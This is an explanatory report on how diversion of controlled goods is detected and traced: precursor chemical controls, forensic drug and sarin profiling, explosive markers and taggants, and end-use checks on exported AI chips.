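INCB has argued for years that the controls work. In its report for 2018, INCB described a "low level of diversion from international legitimate trade", and it has credited PEN Online and PICS with containing such diversion. Its report for 2024 describes few attempts to divert acetic anhydride from international trade and only rare diversions of several other listed chemicals. The stronger claim in the UN Information Service's press release, that diversion is "very low", is about lawfully produced drugs, such as medicines, and the system of national estimates that covers them.

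The claim is plausible for international trade in listed precursors. The best support for it is that traffickers now pay chemists to make close relatives of the listed chemicals, known as designer precursors. They would have little reason to take on that cost and trouble if a factory's ordinary product were easy to get. Governments brought one ecstasy precursor and its parent acid under control in November 2019. By 2023, seizures of the two came to less than 2.5 tons, while seizures of a nearly identical unlisted chemical had reached more than 42 tons.

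The controls therefore seem to have changed where traffickers get their chemicals much more than whether they can get them. Of the 147 substances that governments reported through PICS in the year to November 2024, only 18 were under international control. The same trend was a theme of INCB's 2018 report, where nearly half the chapter on trafficking covered unlisted chemicals. Listing chemicals one at a time leaves the next variant uncontrolled, so governments have begun to list whole families. China did this in 2024 for several groups of designer precursors, and the convention's lists grew by 18 chemicals that December.

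Much of the remaining diversion also happens inside countries, where no one has to send a notice. Most known diversions of acetic anhydride are from domestic sales. Traffickers who once ordered from abroad may now buy from a local wholesaler, so a fall in diversion from international trade would not by itself show that they had stopped.

Diverting a small share of the legal trade in a chemical can be enough to supply heroin production. Governments gave notice of shipments totalling about 0.8 billion litres of acetic anhydride in the year to November 2024. Turning Afghanistan's 2023 opium harvest into heroin would have taken between 12,000 and 67,000 litres, less than one ten-thousandth of that trade. Before the Taliban banned opium poppies, heroin output was about 15 times higher, but supplying it would still have taken well under 1% of the world's shipments.

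INCB also runs PEN Online Light, a voluntary version of its notice system for unlisted chemicals. In its first two years, fifteen exporting governments sent almost 1,700 notices through it, and importing governments objected to about 13%. Most of the objections concerned common industrial chemicals such as acetic acid and caustic soda. A shipment of designer precursors labeled as creamer wouldn't appear in either system.

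## Can a seized drug or chemical agent be traced to its source?

When smugglers declare a chemical as creamer, investigators can't use the shipping papers to trace it and may have only the contents of the drum to work from. Chemists can still learn something from those contents, because methamphetamine samples, for example, contain small amounts of other material that vary with the maker's ingredients and methods. Forensic chemists began studying such differences in 1948 to work out where opium came from, according to *75 years of forensic profiling* (Tittarelli, Dagoli and colleagues, 2024).

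### What is in an impurity profile

A chemical reaction rarely turns all of the starting material into the intended product. Some of it forms by-products instead, which vary with the ingredients and with conditions such as temperature. Makers who use different reactions to produce the same drug therefore leave different by-products. Drugs from plants also keep traces of the plant's other compounds. Opium contains dozens of alkaloids besides morphine, in proportions that vary with the type of poppy and the climate.

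Solvent residues are traces of liquid that crystals trap as they form. Trace elements, mostly metals, can come from a catalyst, the water or the vessel. *State-of-the-Art Analytical Approaches for Illicit Drug Profiling in Forensic Investigations* also lists packaging and cutting agents, the substances dealers add to bulk out a drug, as sources of impurities. Impurities from these two sources are more likely to help identify a distributor than a manufacturer.

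Isotopes are versions of an element whose atoms differ in mass. About 1% of carbon atoms are carbon-13, and nearly all the rest are the lighter carbon-12. Plants take up slightly less carbon-13 than the air contains, and the shortfall depends on the species and its growing conditions. Chemists express the difference in parts per thousand relative to an agreed standard, where R is the ratio of carbon-13 to carbon-12:

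δ = (R of sample ÷ R of standard − 1) × 1000

If the standard has a carbon-13 to carbon-12 ratio of 0.01118 and the sample has a ratio of 0.01083, δ is about −31 per mil. Heroin gets some of its carbon from the poppy and some from the acetic anhydride that makers use to convert morphine into heroin. Chemists who want to know where the poppies grew therefore measure only the morphine part.

### From measurements to the strength of evidence

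Laboratories need a collection of reference samples before they can trace a seizure to its source. The US Drug Enforcement Administration compares seized heroin with more than 7,000 samples from known regions, according to its *2024 Annual Heroin Report* (2025).

The chemists then measure the seized sample. For heroin they use four methods, which cover the main opium alkaloids, trace impurities, solvents, and isotope ratios. These yield 40 to 60 numbers per sample, which a statistical program compares with the reference data. DEA assigns an origin only if the results of the methods agree. According to ACT-IAC's *Drug Signature Program Algorithms* (2022), the software for heroin and cocaine also flags anomalies and low-confidence results.

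The last step is to state how strong the evidence is. A close match is strong evidence only if samples from different sources rarely match as closely. Forensic scientists express this as a likelihood ratio:

LR = probability of this match if the samples share a source ÷ probability of this match if they do not

The numbers in this example are invented. Police seize a drum of precursor and suspect that it comes from a particular factory's batch. The laboratory finds that the drum closely matches a sample the factory kept from that batch. In its reference data, 180 of 200 pairs of samples from the same batch match at least this closely, as do 10 of 1,000 pairs from different batches. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.01, or 90.

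The probability that the drum came from the factory also depends on the other evidence, so a likelihood ratio of 90 doesn't mean a 90% chance. The odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the police already had grounds to put the chance that the drum came from this batch at 1 in 20, the odds rise from 1:19 to 90:19, a probability of 83%. If they had picked the batch from a list of 1,000 equally plausible ones, the probability is only about 8%.

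Suppose isotope ratios match as well, with a likelihood ratio of 5. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 450, and the 83% becomes 96%. But if both matches arise because the factory bought its raw material from a common supplier, multiplying the likelihood ratios counts the same fact twice.

The reference data matter even more. If many factories use that supplier and none of them is in the collection, the true rate of close matches between different batches might be 30% instead of 1%. With the same measurements on the drum, the likelihood ratio for the first match would then fall from 90 to 3, and the probability from 83% to 14%.

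### What the American signature programmes find

DEA profiles heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine mainly to follow trends in drug supply. Its latest cocaine and methamphetamine results are in the *CY 2024 Annual Cocaine Report* (2025) and the *CY 2024 Annual Methamphetamine Report* (2025).

| Drug | Samples from US seizures, 2024 | What chemists assign | Main result | No single answer | Published accuracy |
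|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin | 267 | Region of origin and type of processing | 82% Mexican, by weight | 17%, by weight | None |
| Cocaine | 732, including seizures at sea | Country where the coca grew; processing method | 84% Colombian coca | About 11% | Over 90%, by country |
| Methamphetamine | 486 | Production route and precursor | 97.9% from one precursor, P2P | At most 2% | None |

Chemists now assign an origin to a smaller share of heroin samples than they used to. In 1999 they could name a source area for about 90 to 95% of the 750 to 900 samples they analysed each year, according to DEA's *Heroin Signature Program*. In 2024 they named one for 207 of 267 samples, or 78%. Dilution is part of the reason, since most of the samples that DEA could not classify at all contained less than 5% heroin, usually mixed with fentanyl. The 1999 and 2024 figures don't measure how often the assigned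 origin was correct.

The heroin programme also shows that a production method can mislead investigators about a drug's source once the method spreads to another region. In 2024 chemists classified 75 samples as heroin from Mexican opium refined by a South American method. A laboratory that looked only at the refining would have classified them as South American. The DEA recognised this combination as a separate category in 2015.

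For cocaine, DEA reports that its models have identified the country of origin with more than 90% accuracy since 2000. This figure comes from the laboratory that runs the programme, which doesn't describe how it tested the models. High overall accuracy can also hide large errors for less common sources. Chemists assigned about 4% of the 732 samples, or roughly 29, to Peru. If the model mistook only 3% of the Colombian samples for Peruvian ones, that would account for 18 of the 29. DEA reduces this risk by labelling ambiguous samples "Colombia-Peru", a label it gave to less than 1% of samples in 2022 and 10% in 2024.

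Tracing cocaine to a region within a country has proved harder to sustain. In 2015 DEA began assigning samples to 19 areas within Colombia, Peru and Bolivia, but in later years more and more samples could be traced only to a country. Its laboratory analysed new samples of known origin from Colombia and Peru between 2020 and 2022, and in early 2023 replaced the model it used to assign samples. In most cases the new model can distinguish only northern from southwestern Colombia, and it doesn't divide Peru at all.

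Methamphetamine made entirely from industrial chemicals can't be traced to a place where a crop was grown, so DEA classifies it by synthesis route and precursor. DEA's *CY 2023 Annual Methamphetamine Report* (2024) lists the same main route and precursor as the following year's results. This is useful to regulators because it suggests that diverted cold medicine supplies very little of the methamphetamine that American agencies seize.

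Profiles of samples from other countries can help show whether a diversion took place. In 2024 DEA tested 17 methamphetamine samples submitted by its Bahrain office and found that all of them were made from the ephedra plant. As with the two tons of ephedrine at Rotterdam, this suggests that the source was not a pharmaceutical factory. Two of three samples from Thailand were made from synthetic ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which someone may have diverted from lawful trade, but the profiles didn't identify the factory.

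### The sarin used in Syria

On 21 August 2013 sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of civilians in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The following year the Syrian government handed over its declared chemical weapons stockpile for destruction. This gave investigators a reference sample from a suspect's own stockpile, which is rare in such cases.

Sarin is difficult to find in victims because the body quickly changes it, so analysts look for the substances it leaves behind. Two laboratories designated by the OPCW, the chemical weapons treaty body, tested tissue from a woman who died in the 2013 attack, and both confirmed that sarin had poisoned her, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Fact Sheet Chemical Warfare Agents* (2026). Such a test identifies the agent, but to find out who made it, chemists also need its impurities, which they are more likely to find in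 soil or munition fragments.

A dispute soon began over hexamine, a common industrial chemical found in samples from Ghouta. Dan Kaszeta, a former officer in the US Army Chemical Corps, argued that it pointed to the Syrian government because Syria had used hexamine in its sarin programme. He later said that nobody had found it in other countries' sarin programmes, according to the South China Morning Post's *Syrian scientists made sarin used in chemical attacks, France claims*. Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejected the argument in a 44-page report and called some of Kaszeta's claims "fraudulent", according to Bellingcat's *What We Know About Hexamine and Syria's Sarin* (2018).

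Hexamine alone was weak evidence because it has ordinary uses, including in heating tablets and explosives. The UN mission's results were also inconsistent. Kaszeta noted in *Initial Observations on 12 Dec UN report* (2013) that one laboratory reported hexamine in a sample in the final report, while the earlier report had shown none, though he thought there could be many reasons for that.

The evidence became stronger after sarin killed people in Khan Shaykhun, in northern Syria, on 4 April 2017. That month a French government assessment attributed the sarin to Syrian scientists, citing hexamine among its evidence. An OPCW fact-finding mission then confirmed that someone had used sarin or a similar substance. By then nobody seriously disputed this, and the Syrian government had supplied material, according to the OPCW (2017). The mission's laboratories also found other chemicals with the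 sarin, as quoted in Al-Bab's *Syria agrees sarin was used in Khan Sheikhoun* (2017).

The mission's mandate was only to establish whether chemical weapons had been used. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, a separate UN-OPCW inquiry, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, worked from the mission's findings and could name those responsible. In October 2017 the inquiry said it was confident that the Syrian government was responsible for releasing sarin at Khan Shaykhun. It relied on evidence about aircraft and the bomb crater as well as the chemistry. The inquiry closed the next month after Russia blocked its renewal at the UN Security Council.

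At the inquiry's request, OPCW laboratories had also looked for links between the Khan Shaykhun samples and the stockpile Syria handed over in 2014. The Express Tribune reported that diplomats and scientists told Reuters in January 2018 that the laboratories had found the same markers in samples from Ghouta, Khan Shaykhun and Khan al-Assal, the site of another attack in 2013. Two compounds in the Ghouta sample matched those at Khan Shaykhun, according to Firstpost's *Test links Syrian government's chemical weapons to sarin attack during civil war*. One forms from sarin and hexamine, and the other appears during sarin production.

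This largely answers the objection that the hexamine came from an explosive. Bomb residue might explain hexamine near a crater, but it would be a strange coincidence for it to react with sarin and leave the same compound at separate sites, alongside a second matching marker. The Jordan Times reported that independent experts called the findings the strongest scientific evidence to date that the government was responsible for Ghouta. One of Reuters' sources said the laboratory work was serious but should be repeated a few times. The public evidence for this comparison is still a news report, not published measurements that other chemists could check.

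*A Sarin Blame Shell Game* (2020), a critic's blog post, argues that even if the formulas matched entirely, someone could have copied the government's formula, stolen its sarin, or obtained it from a state that supported the opposition. The post is a weak source, but its logic is sound, because stolen sarin has the same impurities as sarin that the army fires. Copying the formula is less plausible, since the forger would have needed to know about the minor impurities and reproduce them along with the hexamine. Investigators ruled out theft mainly with other evidence, such as who had aircraft overhead.

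Chemical analysis could not show whether any material was stolen, but it does raise a question about Syria's stockpile. The attack on Khan Shaykhun came three years after Syria handed over the chemicals it had declared. If the sarin used there was of the same make as the stockpile, then someone had kept some of the old material or could still produce it in the same way. Either would have been hard to detect from the declared quantities, because Syria had supplied those figures itself.

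The OPCW later set up its own team to identify perpetrators. In April 2020 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

### How well have laboratories done in tests?

The OPCW tests its designated laboratories every year. Chemists spike soil or liquid samples with several reportable chemicals at 1 to 50 parts per million, and often add diesel fuel or similar material to make the chemicals harder to find. A laboratory that identifies even one chemical incorrectly fails and loses its designation, according to the 2026 paper *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals in the Unambiguous Identification*. Because the tests measure whether a laboratory can recognise a nerve agent, not whether it can tell who made it, a perfect record is little evidence that an attribution like the one in Syria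 is reliable.

Research on attribution usually starts with samples scientists make themselves. In 2021 Ovenden and co-workers made fentanyl's immediate precursor, ANPP, by several methods, and compared the impurities left by two common ways of turning it into fentanyl. They found 21 impurities specific to one and 22 specific to the other, according to the 2026 review *Recent Contributions of Organic Synthesis to Forensic Science*. The impurity profiles were also reproducible when the chemists repeated a method. These results are good evidence that the patterns exist, but weaker evidence that an analyst could recognize them in a street sample, which may be mostly filler and contain fentanyl from several makers.

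To measure how often a comparison gives the wrong answer, researchers need many samples of known origin. *A ground truth data set of gas chromatography mass spectrometry* (2023) provides data from such samples of ecstasy. A single chemist made every sample under controlled conditions, so researchers can check a matching method's results against the record. But one careful chemist is likely to produce more consistent samples than several illicit laboratories, so methods will probably be less accurate on seized samples than on these. The data set's creators suggest that others add samples to show how much profiles vary between chemists.

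Tittarelli and colleagues describe a broader approach called chemical attribution signatures. Researchers analyze degradation products and the substances the body makes from a drug or poison, as well as impurities from production. This could help when the original substance has broken down, as sarin does. It also requires knowing how each impurity changes over time, because two samples from the same batch may look different after one has spent a week in the sun.

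### Why a match seldom reveals the diversion

A seized shipment can have more than one origin. In 2024 DEA tested three samples from one 21-kilogram cocaine seizure in Costa Rica. The model assigned one sample to southwestern Colombia and another to Peru, but could not distinguish between the two countries for the third. Traffickers may have combined cocaine from several suppliers, or the model may have misclassified a sample. If someone blends powders from different sources before sale, a single sample could contain several profiles.

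Makers can also remove the evidence by purifying their product. About 92% of the methamphetamine samples that DEA profiled were more than 95% pure. A few of the purest samples may contain too few impurities to identify the synthesis route, and DEA classes these as "unknown". Producers mostly purify a drug because customers want it pure, so the profile can disappear even when no one is trying to evade profiling. A few producers try to imitate another product. In 2024 chemists found a sample in Virginia that looked like Mexican black tar heroin, but the heroin in it had the profile of a South American process.

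A lawful chemical should be easier to match than an illicit one, because its maker can supply a sample from each batch. But a factory might divide one batch among 40 customers, so even after a perfect match, investigators would need the sales records, and perhaps a stock count at each customer, to learn which one lost a drum. The impurities could not date the theft, because they would be the same before and after it. A manufacturer can narrow the search by adding an identifying code to the chemical. Geneticists try to make a similar inference about which laboratory designed a piece of DNA.

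These methods require a large enough sample. Police in Ghana gave DEA heroin of 92% purity from a passenger's luggage. Partial analysis indicated that it came from Southeast Asia, which fitted the passenger's flight from Bangkok, but there was too little powder to finish the tests, so the official classification is "insufficient sample". The ephedrine and pseudoephedrine that the French authorities released because of a false email must also have had a chemical profile, but it will be useful only if some of the chemical, or a drug made from it, is found.

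## What has marking explosives achieved?

Explosives makers mark their products for two reasons. A detection marker is a chemical that makes an explosive easier for a machine or a dog to find, without indicating who made it. An identification taggant carries a code for the maker and the date of manufacture, usually on particles tough enough to survive a blast.

Neither additive reveals a theft from a store. A taggant helps only with tracing, and a marker alarm shows only that explosive is nearby, which suggests diversion in an airport queue but not at a quarry.

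### Detection markers and the Montreal convention

In December 1988 a bomb made from plastic explosive destroyed a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. In September 1989 another bomb brought down a French airliner over Niger and killed 170.

Plastic explosive is hard to detect by smell because its main ingredients barely evaporate. At room temperature, the vapour of ethylene glycol dinitrate (EGDN), which many dynamites contain, can reach 37 parts per million in air. The vapour of RDX, a common ingredient of plastic explosives, can reach only 2 parts per trillion, about 18 million times less, according to *Taggant Research Review*, a chapter of a 1980 report to the US Congress.

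In March 1991 governments agreed a treaty in Montreal that requires its members to ban the manufacture and trade of unmarked plastic explosives. Its technical annex listed four markers: EGDN, DMNB (2,3-dimethyl-2,3-dinitrobutane), and the para and ortho forms of mononitrotoluene. All four evaporate far more readily than RDX, so a small amount mixed into the explosive gives off vapor that a detector can pick up.

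The United States chose DMNB as its marker, as did Switzerland for its military and sheet explosives, according to the National Research Council's *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998). DMNB has few other uses, so an alarm rarely has an innocent cause. Switzerland saw why this matters when it tried markers in emulsion explosives, which are used for blasting. The detectors picked out explosives workers and people taking heart medicine but did not identify any criminals.

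More than 150 states have joined the convention, which gave each three years to use up, destroy or mark its civilian stocks of unmarked plastic explosive, and fifteen years to do the same with police and military stocks. It came into force in 1998, so the longer deadline passed in 2013 for the first members. Explosive already built into authorised military devices is exempt, and the deadlines have little effect on stock that a government had lost track of before it joined.

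A detector that looks only for the marker would miss all of this old material. British officials made this point to the council in 1997. They thought airports might need separate detectors for marked and unmarked explosives, and expected better detectors to make markers less relevant. There is no good public count of bombs found through their markers. The Swiss caught two people entering the country with plastic explosive strapped to their bodies, but only because the two were behaving suspiciously.

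### How a plastic chip carries a code

The best-tested taggant is a chip of hard plastic about 0.4 mm across, which the 3M Company developed in the 1970s and the firm Microtrace later took over. The order of its coloured layers forms a code. For example, a factory might use one sequence for everything it makes from January to June and another from July to December.

The version used in Switzerland has nine layers in seven colours. If neighbouring layers must differ in colour, there are 7 × 6⁸ possible sequences, or about 11.8 million. Fewer are usable, because some colours are hard to tell apart. The eight-layer American version had about 6 million usable sequences.

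One face of each taggant chip glows under ultraviolet light and the other contains iron powder, so investigators can find the chips with a lamp and pick them up with a magnet. In Switzerland, specialists from the police laboratory in Zurich collect the debris from large bombings. The low pressure behind the blast wave sucks light material such as taggants into the crater, while heavy parts such as timers fly outwards. The specialists vacuum the centre of the crater, sieve the debris and run a magnet over the finest part. They put what the magnet catches into a dense salt solution, where the chips float, and read the chips' colours under a microscope.

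The laboratory accepts a result only if it finds at least ten taggant chips. Swiss dynamite contains 0.25 grams of taggant per kilogram, or about 1,650 chips, so fewer than 1% need to be recovered from the debris. Even so, Swiss officials considered this concentration marginal and wanted to double it.

Results vary greatly with the size and type of bomb. In American tests, more than 1,000 chips survived when half a pound of one dynamite exploded in a steel chamber, but only scores survived when the same explosive was in a pipe bomb. Boosters, the small, powerful charges that set off less sensitive explosives, left fewer than two chips per pound. In a 1998 test in Israel, ATF and its partners blew up a truck using a ton of explosive that contained a pound of chips, which would be millions of particles, and recovered nine. High winds delayed the search until the next day, so the test was harsher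 than some real cases would be.

### The American trial

In 1977 ATF put a contractor, the Aerospace Corporation, in charge of its taggant programme. According to the National Research Council, manufacturers then made more than 6 million pounds of tagged dynamite and water gel (a water-based blasting explosive), which miners and blasters used in their normal work. The trial showed that factories could add the taggants on ordinary production lines.

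It produced much less evidence about crime. The tagged explosive was about 1% of one year's American output of dynamite and similar products, so few bombers would have come across it. By 1980 taggants had played a part in only one case that reached court. The defendant, McFillen, was convicted, but people were still arguing in 1998 about how much the taggant evidence had contributed.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Taggants in Explosives* (1980) advised Congress that taggants would help in investigating almost all significant bombings with commercial explosives if the remaining technical problems could be solved, but would be much less useful against the most skilled terrorists. It estimated that a moderate programme, including detection markers and 1,500 sensors, would cost about $45 million a year. A programme that also covered bulk blasting explosives and changed codes more often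 would cost $268 million.

Safety was the main technical problem. At high temperatures and concentrations, the taggant chips reacted with one brand of smokeless powder, used in ammunition, and with one TNT-based booster material. The report recommended treating the chips as incompatible with both until further tests were done. A lawsuit also blamed taggants for a 1979 explosion at a booster factory in Arkansas. The parties settled out of court, and the National Research Council couldn't establish whether there had been any taggants at the site.

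By early 1980 the explosives industry had stopped cooperating with the tests. The Office of Technology Assessment told Congress that its findings were consistent with passing a law to require taggants, waiting for more development, or looking for other ways to help the police. Congress chose not to require taggants and ended funding for ATF's research on them.

### The Swiss mandate

Switzerland began requiring taggants in the same year. It had suffered a series of terrorist attacks, and other European countries had complained that Swiss explosives were too easy to obtain. Before the new law, neither farmers nor companies had to lock up their explosives.

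At first each type of product needed its own code. Factories could not manage this and often ended up with two different taggants in one product. The Swiss dropped the rule after two years. Since then a manufacturer has been able to use one code for everything it makes in a six-month period, or for up to 300 tonnes if it reaches that limit sooner.

The simpler rule makes tracing less precise. One code can cover more than 50 products sold to as many as 300 distributors and users. Swiss officials told ATF that they could always trace taggants to the manufacturer and the period of manufacture, but not always to the last lawful buyer. The Zurich laboratory wanted to change codes every three months, which would narrow the list of possible buyers.

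### Do the Swiss figures show that taggants solve cases?

The Swiss recorded 254 bomb attacks from 1984 to 1994.

| | Attacks | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| With taggants | 63 | 28 | 44.4% |
| Without taggants | 191 | 31 | 16.2% |
| Total | 254 | 59 | 23.2% |

Appendix F of the National Research Council's report gives a total of 54 solved cases, or 21.3%, but its two groups of solved cases, 28 and 31, add up to 59. ATF, which visited the same officials, gives 59. The appendix may have mixed up two ways of dividing the cases. Its text mentions 23 solved cases with improvised devices and 31 solved safe-breakings, which add up to 54, but describes them all as cases with tagged explosives. That would make the success rate for tagged explosives 86%, not 44%. Both reports give the same two rates, so the error affects only the total.

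If the police had been equally likely to solve both kinds of case, a gap as wide as the one between 44% and 16% would appear by chance less than once in 10,000 times. But the cases differed in more than the presence of taggants.

The most important difference between the tagged and untagged cases is the type of explosive. Only explosives made for blasting had to contain taggants, and buyers needed a licence, a training course and police approval. Black powder for sport shooting had no taggants, and people could buy it without a licence or identification. The police may therefore have solved more of the tagged cases simply because far fewer people could lawfully obtain the explosive, and their names were on file.

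The laboratory also classified an explosive as untagged whenever its staff found no taggants. A bomb made of tagged dynamite could therefore end up in the "without" row if rain or firefighters had washed away the debris, and such a case would also be harder to solve for other reasons. Between 1989 and 1994, Swiss records list 21 uses of untagged dynamite in bombings and only 10 of tagged dynamite, although the rule had been in force for at least nine years. Some of the untagged dynamite was probably old, imported or stolen abroad, but the laboratory may have missed the taggants in other cases.

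An invented example shows how a difference in the mix of cases could produce the whole gap. Suppose police solve 60% of bombings by people with access to licensed explosives and 10% of those by teenagers with shooting powder, and taggants make no difference to either. If 69% of the tagged cases and 12% of the untagged ones belong to the first group, police will solve 44% of tagged cases and 16% of untagged ones. The real mix is unknown. Comparing tagged dynamite with untagged dynamite would be fairer, but the published figures don't allow it.

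Police solved 28 of the 63 tagged cases and would have solved about 10 at the lower rate, so if taggants explained the whole difference, they would account for about 18 additional solved cases in ten years. The true number is probably smaller. The Zurich laboratory estimated that taggants had been among the evidence in about 15 prosecutions since 1980, fewer than the 28 tagged cases solved in the decade from 1984 alone. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because one trial can cover several bombings and a taggant can give police a lead without being used in court. Still, they suggest that police solved many of these cases mainly by other means.

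Swiss officials told ATF that taggants had no causal effect on the rate of prosecution. They valued taggants for identifying stolen explosives and for linking bombings by the same person, neither of which the solved-case figures measure. They also believed the law as a whole had greatly deterred theft, though they attributed the sharp fall in thefts to its storage rules. The National Academies' *History of Taggant Research and Use* describes the usefulness of the Swiss experience as controversial.

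### Objections and replies

In 1998 the National Research Council recommended that the United States not require taggants for the time being, mainly because of the cost. That cost depends almost entirely on which explosives a rule would cover.

The coarse chips that the Swiss use would add about 9 cents to the cost of a pound of explosive. That is 6% of the price of a premium dynamite at $1.50 a pound, but 60% of the price of ammonium nitrate mixed with fuel oil, the standard bulk blasting explosive, at 15 cents. The United States used about 5 billion pounds of explosives a year, so tagging them all would have cost some $450 million for the chips alone. Less than 5% of those explosives were sensitive enough for a single detonator to set off, and tagging only those would have cost under $23 million.

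Supporters of a limited programme could also argue that tagging only the boosters might be enough, because a bulk explosive needs a sensitive booster to set it off. The council took this idea seriously, but nobody had shown that investigators could find the few tagging chips that survived from the booster in the debris of a large bomb.

Safety is a weaker objection. ATF found no report of an accident caused by taggants in Switzerland, where manufacturers had made some 50,000 tonnes of tagged explosives by 1996. But the Swiss make a narrow range of products, so their record is little evidence about the safety of tagging the TNT-based boosters that caused trouble in the American tests. A regulator could exempt these boosters until someone solved the problem, but this would leave a gap in the system.

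Contamination would be a new problem for a country with large mines. Chips from explosives used to mine gypsum might end up in wallboard, and the rubble of any bombed building would then contain many codes unrelated to the bomb. Glass, ceramics and electronics companies also worried that foreign particles could spoil their raw materials. Switzerland has almost no mining, so its experience doesn't show how serious contamination would be elsewhere. The council expected fewer stray chips if only packaged explosives had to contain them.

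The hardest objection to answer is that most bombers don't use commercial explosives. In Switzerland, only a quarter of bombings involved tagged material. Pipe bombs there were usually filled with sport-shooting powder or fireworks mixtures, which the tagging rule didn't cover. Commercial high explosives also accounted for a small share of bombings in the United States. The IRA made its largest bombs from fertiliser, which it could get from sympathetic farmers, and British officials saw little point in an expensive taggant programme to confirm what they already knew.

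Experts also disagreed about whether a taggant rule would push more bombers towards untagged materials. Explosives specialists told the Office of Technology Assessment in 1980 that it would, while police and experts on terrorism thought most bombers wouldn't bother. The Swiss figures can't settle this because they don't compare the materials bombers used before and after the law.

### Codes on the packaging

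Since 1970 American manufacturers have printed a date-shift code on cartridges of high explosive, showing the maker, the product, and the day and shift of manufacture. Manufacturers and distributors record who buys each lot. When police recover an unexploded bomb or a stolen case, ATF can give the code to the manufacturer and follow the sales records through distributors to a list of the last lawful buyers. Markings of this kind helped ATF with 240 traces in 1995, though that figure doesn't show how many cases were solved. The Swiss reported far less activity for taggants.

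A printed code can lead to a short list of buyers, but it is usually lost in the explosion or when a thief throws away the wrapper. A Swiss taggant can survive the explosion but leads to a long list of buyers. The council considered taggants most useful where a blast left no other residue, since chemists can often identify a dynamite or a manufacturer's ammonium nitrate from the residue alone.

In 2004, bombers killed more than 190 people on trains in Madrid with dynamite diverted from a mine in northern Spain. A 2008 European Union directive made the printed code more precise by requiring manufacturers and importers to put a unique code on each cartridge, detonator or other unit of civil explosive, both as text and in scannable form. The marking rules took effect in 2013 and the record-keeping rules in 2015. Companies must keep the records for ten years and be able to identify who holds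 any unit.

| System | Where the code is | What it identifies | Can police read it after a blast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss taggant | Mixed into the explosive | Maker and a period of up to six months | Often, if they find ten chips |
| US date-shift code | On the packaging | Maker, product, day and shift | Rarely |
| EU unit code | On each cartridge or detonator | The individual unit | Rarely, though parts of a detonator may survive |

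Unit codes can also help detect diversion, which neither the Swiss nor the American system was designed to do. A storekeeper who scans every cartridge in and out can see which ones are missing. If a cartridge is recovered and its last recorded owner has reported no loss, there has been a theft or a false record. Like any stock check, scanning misses cartridges that a worker has falsely recorded as fired, unless the police later find them. Explosives that a truck pumps straight into a blast hole are exempt from coding because there is no unit to label.

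Policy seems to have changed little since 2020. The United States still has no general requirement for identification taggants. The Swiss figures for 1984 to 1994 still appear to be the only sizeable published comparison of cases with and without taggants.

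## How are diverted AI chips found?

The rack found in Shanghai had a serial number, much as each cartridge of civil explosive in the European Union has a unit code. The maker can use the number to identify the machine and its first buyer. But that buyer may resell it, and it can pass through several more hands before anyone switches it on. To detect a diversion, someone has to match a record from the start of this process with a record or a machine at the end.

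### Records between Nvidia and a data centre

Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which combine them with other companies' components and sell the finished machines to data centres or cloud providers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described this chain to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. Machines often also pass through local distributors.

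| Step | Record | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells chips to a server maker | Nvidia's sales records | Nvidia, and investigators who ask for them |
| The maker sells a finished server | Serial number, sales ledger, export permits | The maker; an outsider with the serial number may find the maker and model in a warranty database |
| A distributor resells it | Invoice, sometimes a written promise not to divert it | Usually only the buyer and seller |
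| It crosses a border | Customs declaration with description, product code, price and consignee | Customs officers, and in some countries the clients of trade-data firms |
| A data centre installs it | Purchase contract, loan documents | The owner, its lenders, and anyone who finds a published copy |

People at one step can rarely see the records from the others. Huang told senators that the smuggled chips came from "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). This explanation suits Nvidia because it places the smuggling where the company couldn't see it, but it also fits the Shanghai case, in which only the server maker could identify the rack's buyer.

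Governments along the route may know even less. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its background checks on them, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*. His request suggests that his officials did not already have a list of the buyers.

Repair requests could be another source of evidence, since an owner who wants a server fixed has to identify it. However, Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). This policy makes smuggled servers less attractive, but it also gives their owners no reason to contact Nvidia.

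### What happens in an end-use check

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the export controls on chips. It learns whether a buyer has diverted an item mainly through end-use checks, in which American officials visit the foreign buyer. In a pre-license check, before the goods ship, officials check whether the buyer is genuine. In a post-shipment verification, they check whether the buyer still has the goods and is using them as promised.

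BIS specialists choose which shipments to check and notify the foreign government, the company or both. An officer then visits the buyer, looks for the goods and collects evidence such as photographs. The officer recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor makes the final decision, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined checks related to Russia and Belarus.

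A favourable rating means the buyer is complying fully with the licence and the regulations. An unfavourable rating means there are signs of a violation, such as unauthorised use or a transfer to another user or place. An unverified rating means the officer couldn't complete the check, for instance because the buyer refused to cooperate or nobody could locate the item.

After an unfavourable or unverified rating, specialists are supposed to put the buyer on an internal watch list so that its future licence applications get closer scrutiny. An unfavourable rating should also lead to a preliminary investigation. After an unverified rating, specialists can nominate the buyer for the Unverified List, which names foreign companies that officials couldn't confirm were genuine.

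This kind of check works better for AI servers than for explosives or chemicals. A quarry uses up its explosives, but a server should still be in its data center a year after delivery, so even a late visit can reveal that it is missing. But because companies get advance notice, one that has sold its servers could borrow others for the day, as a state might borrow nuclear material during an IAEA inspection. To rule this out, an officer would have to count the machines and check their serial numbers against the seller's records.

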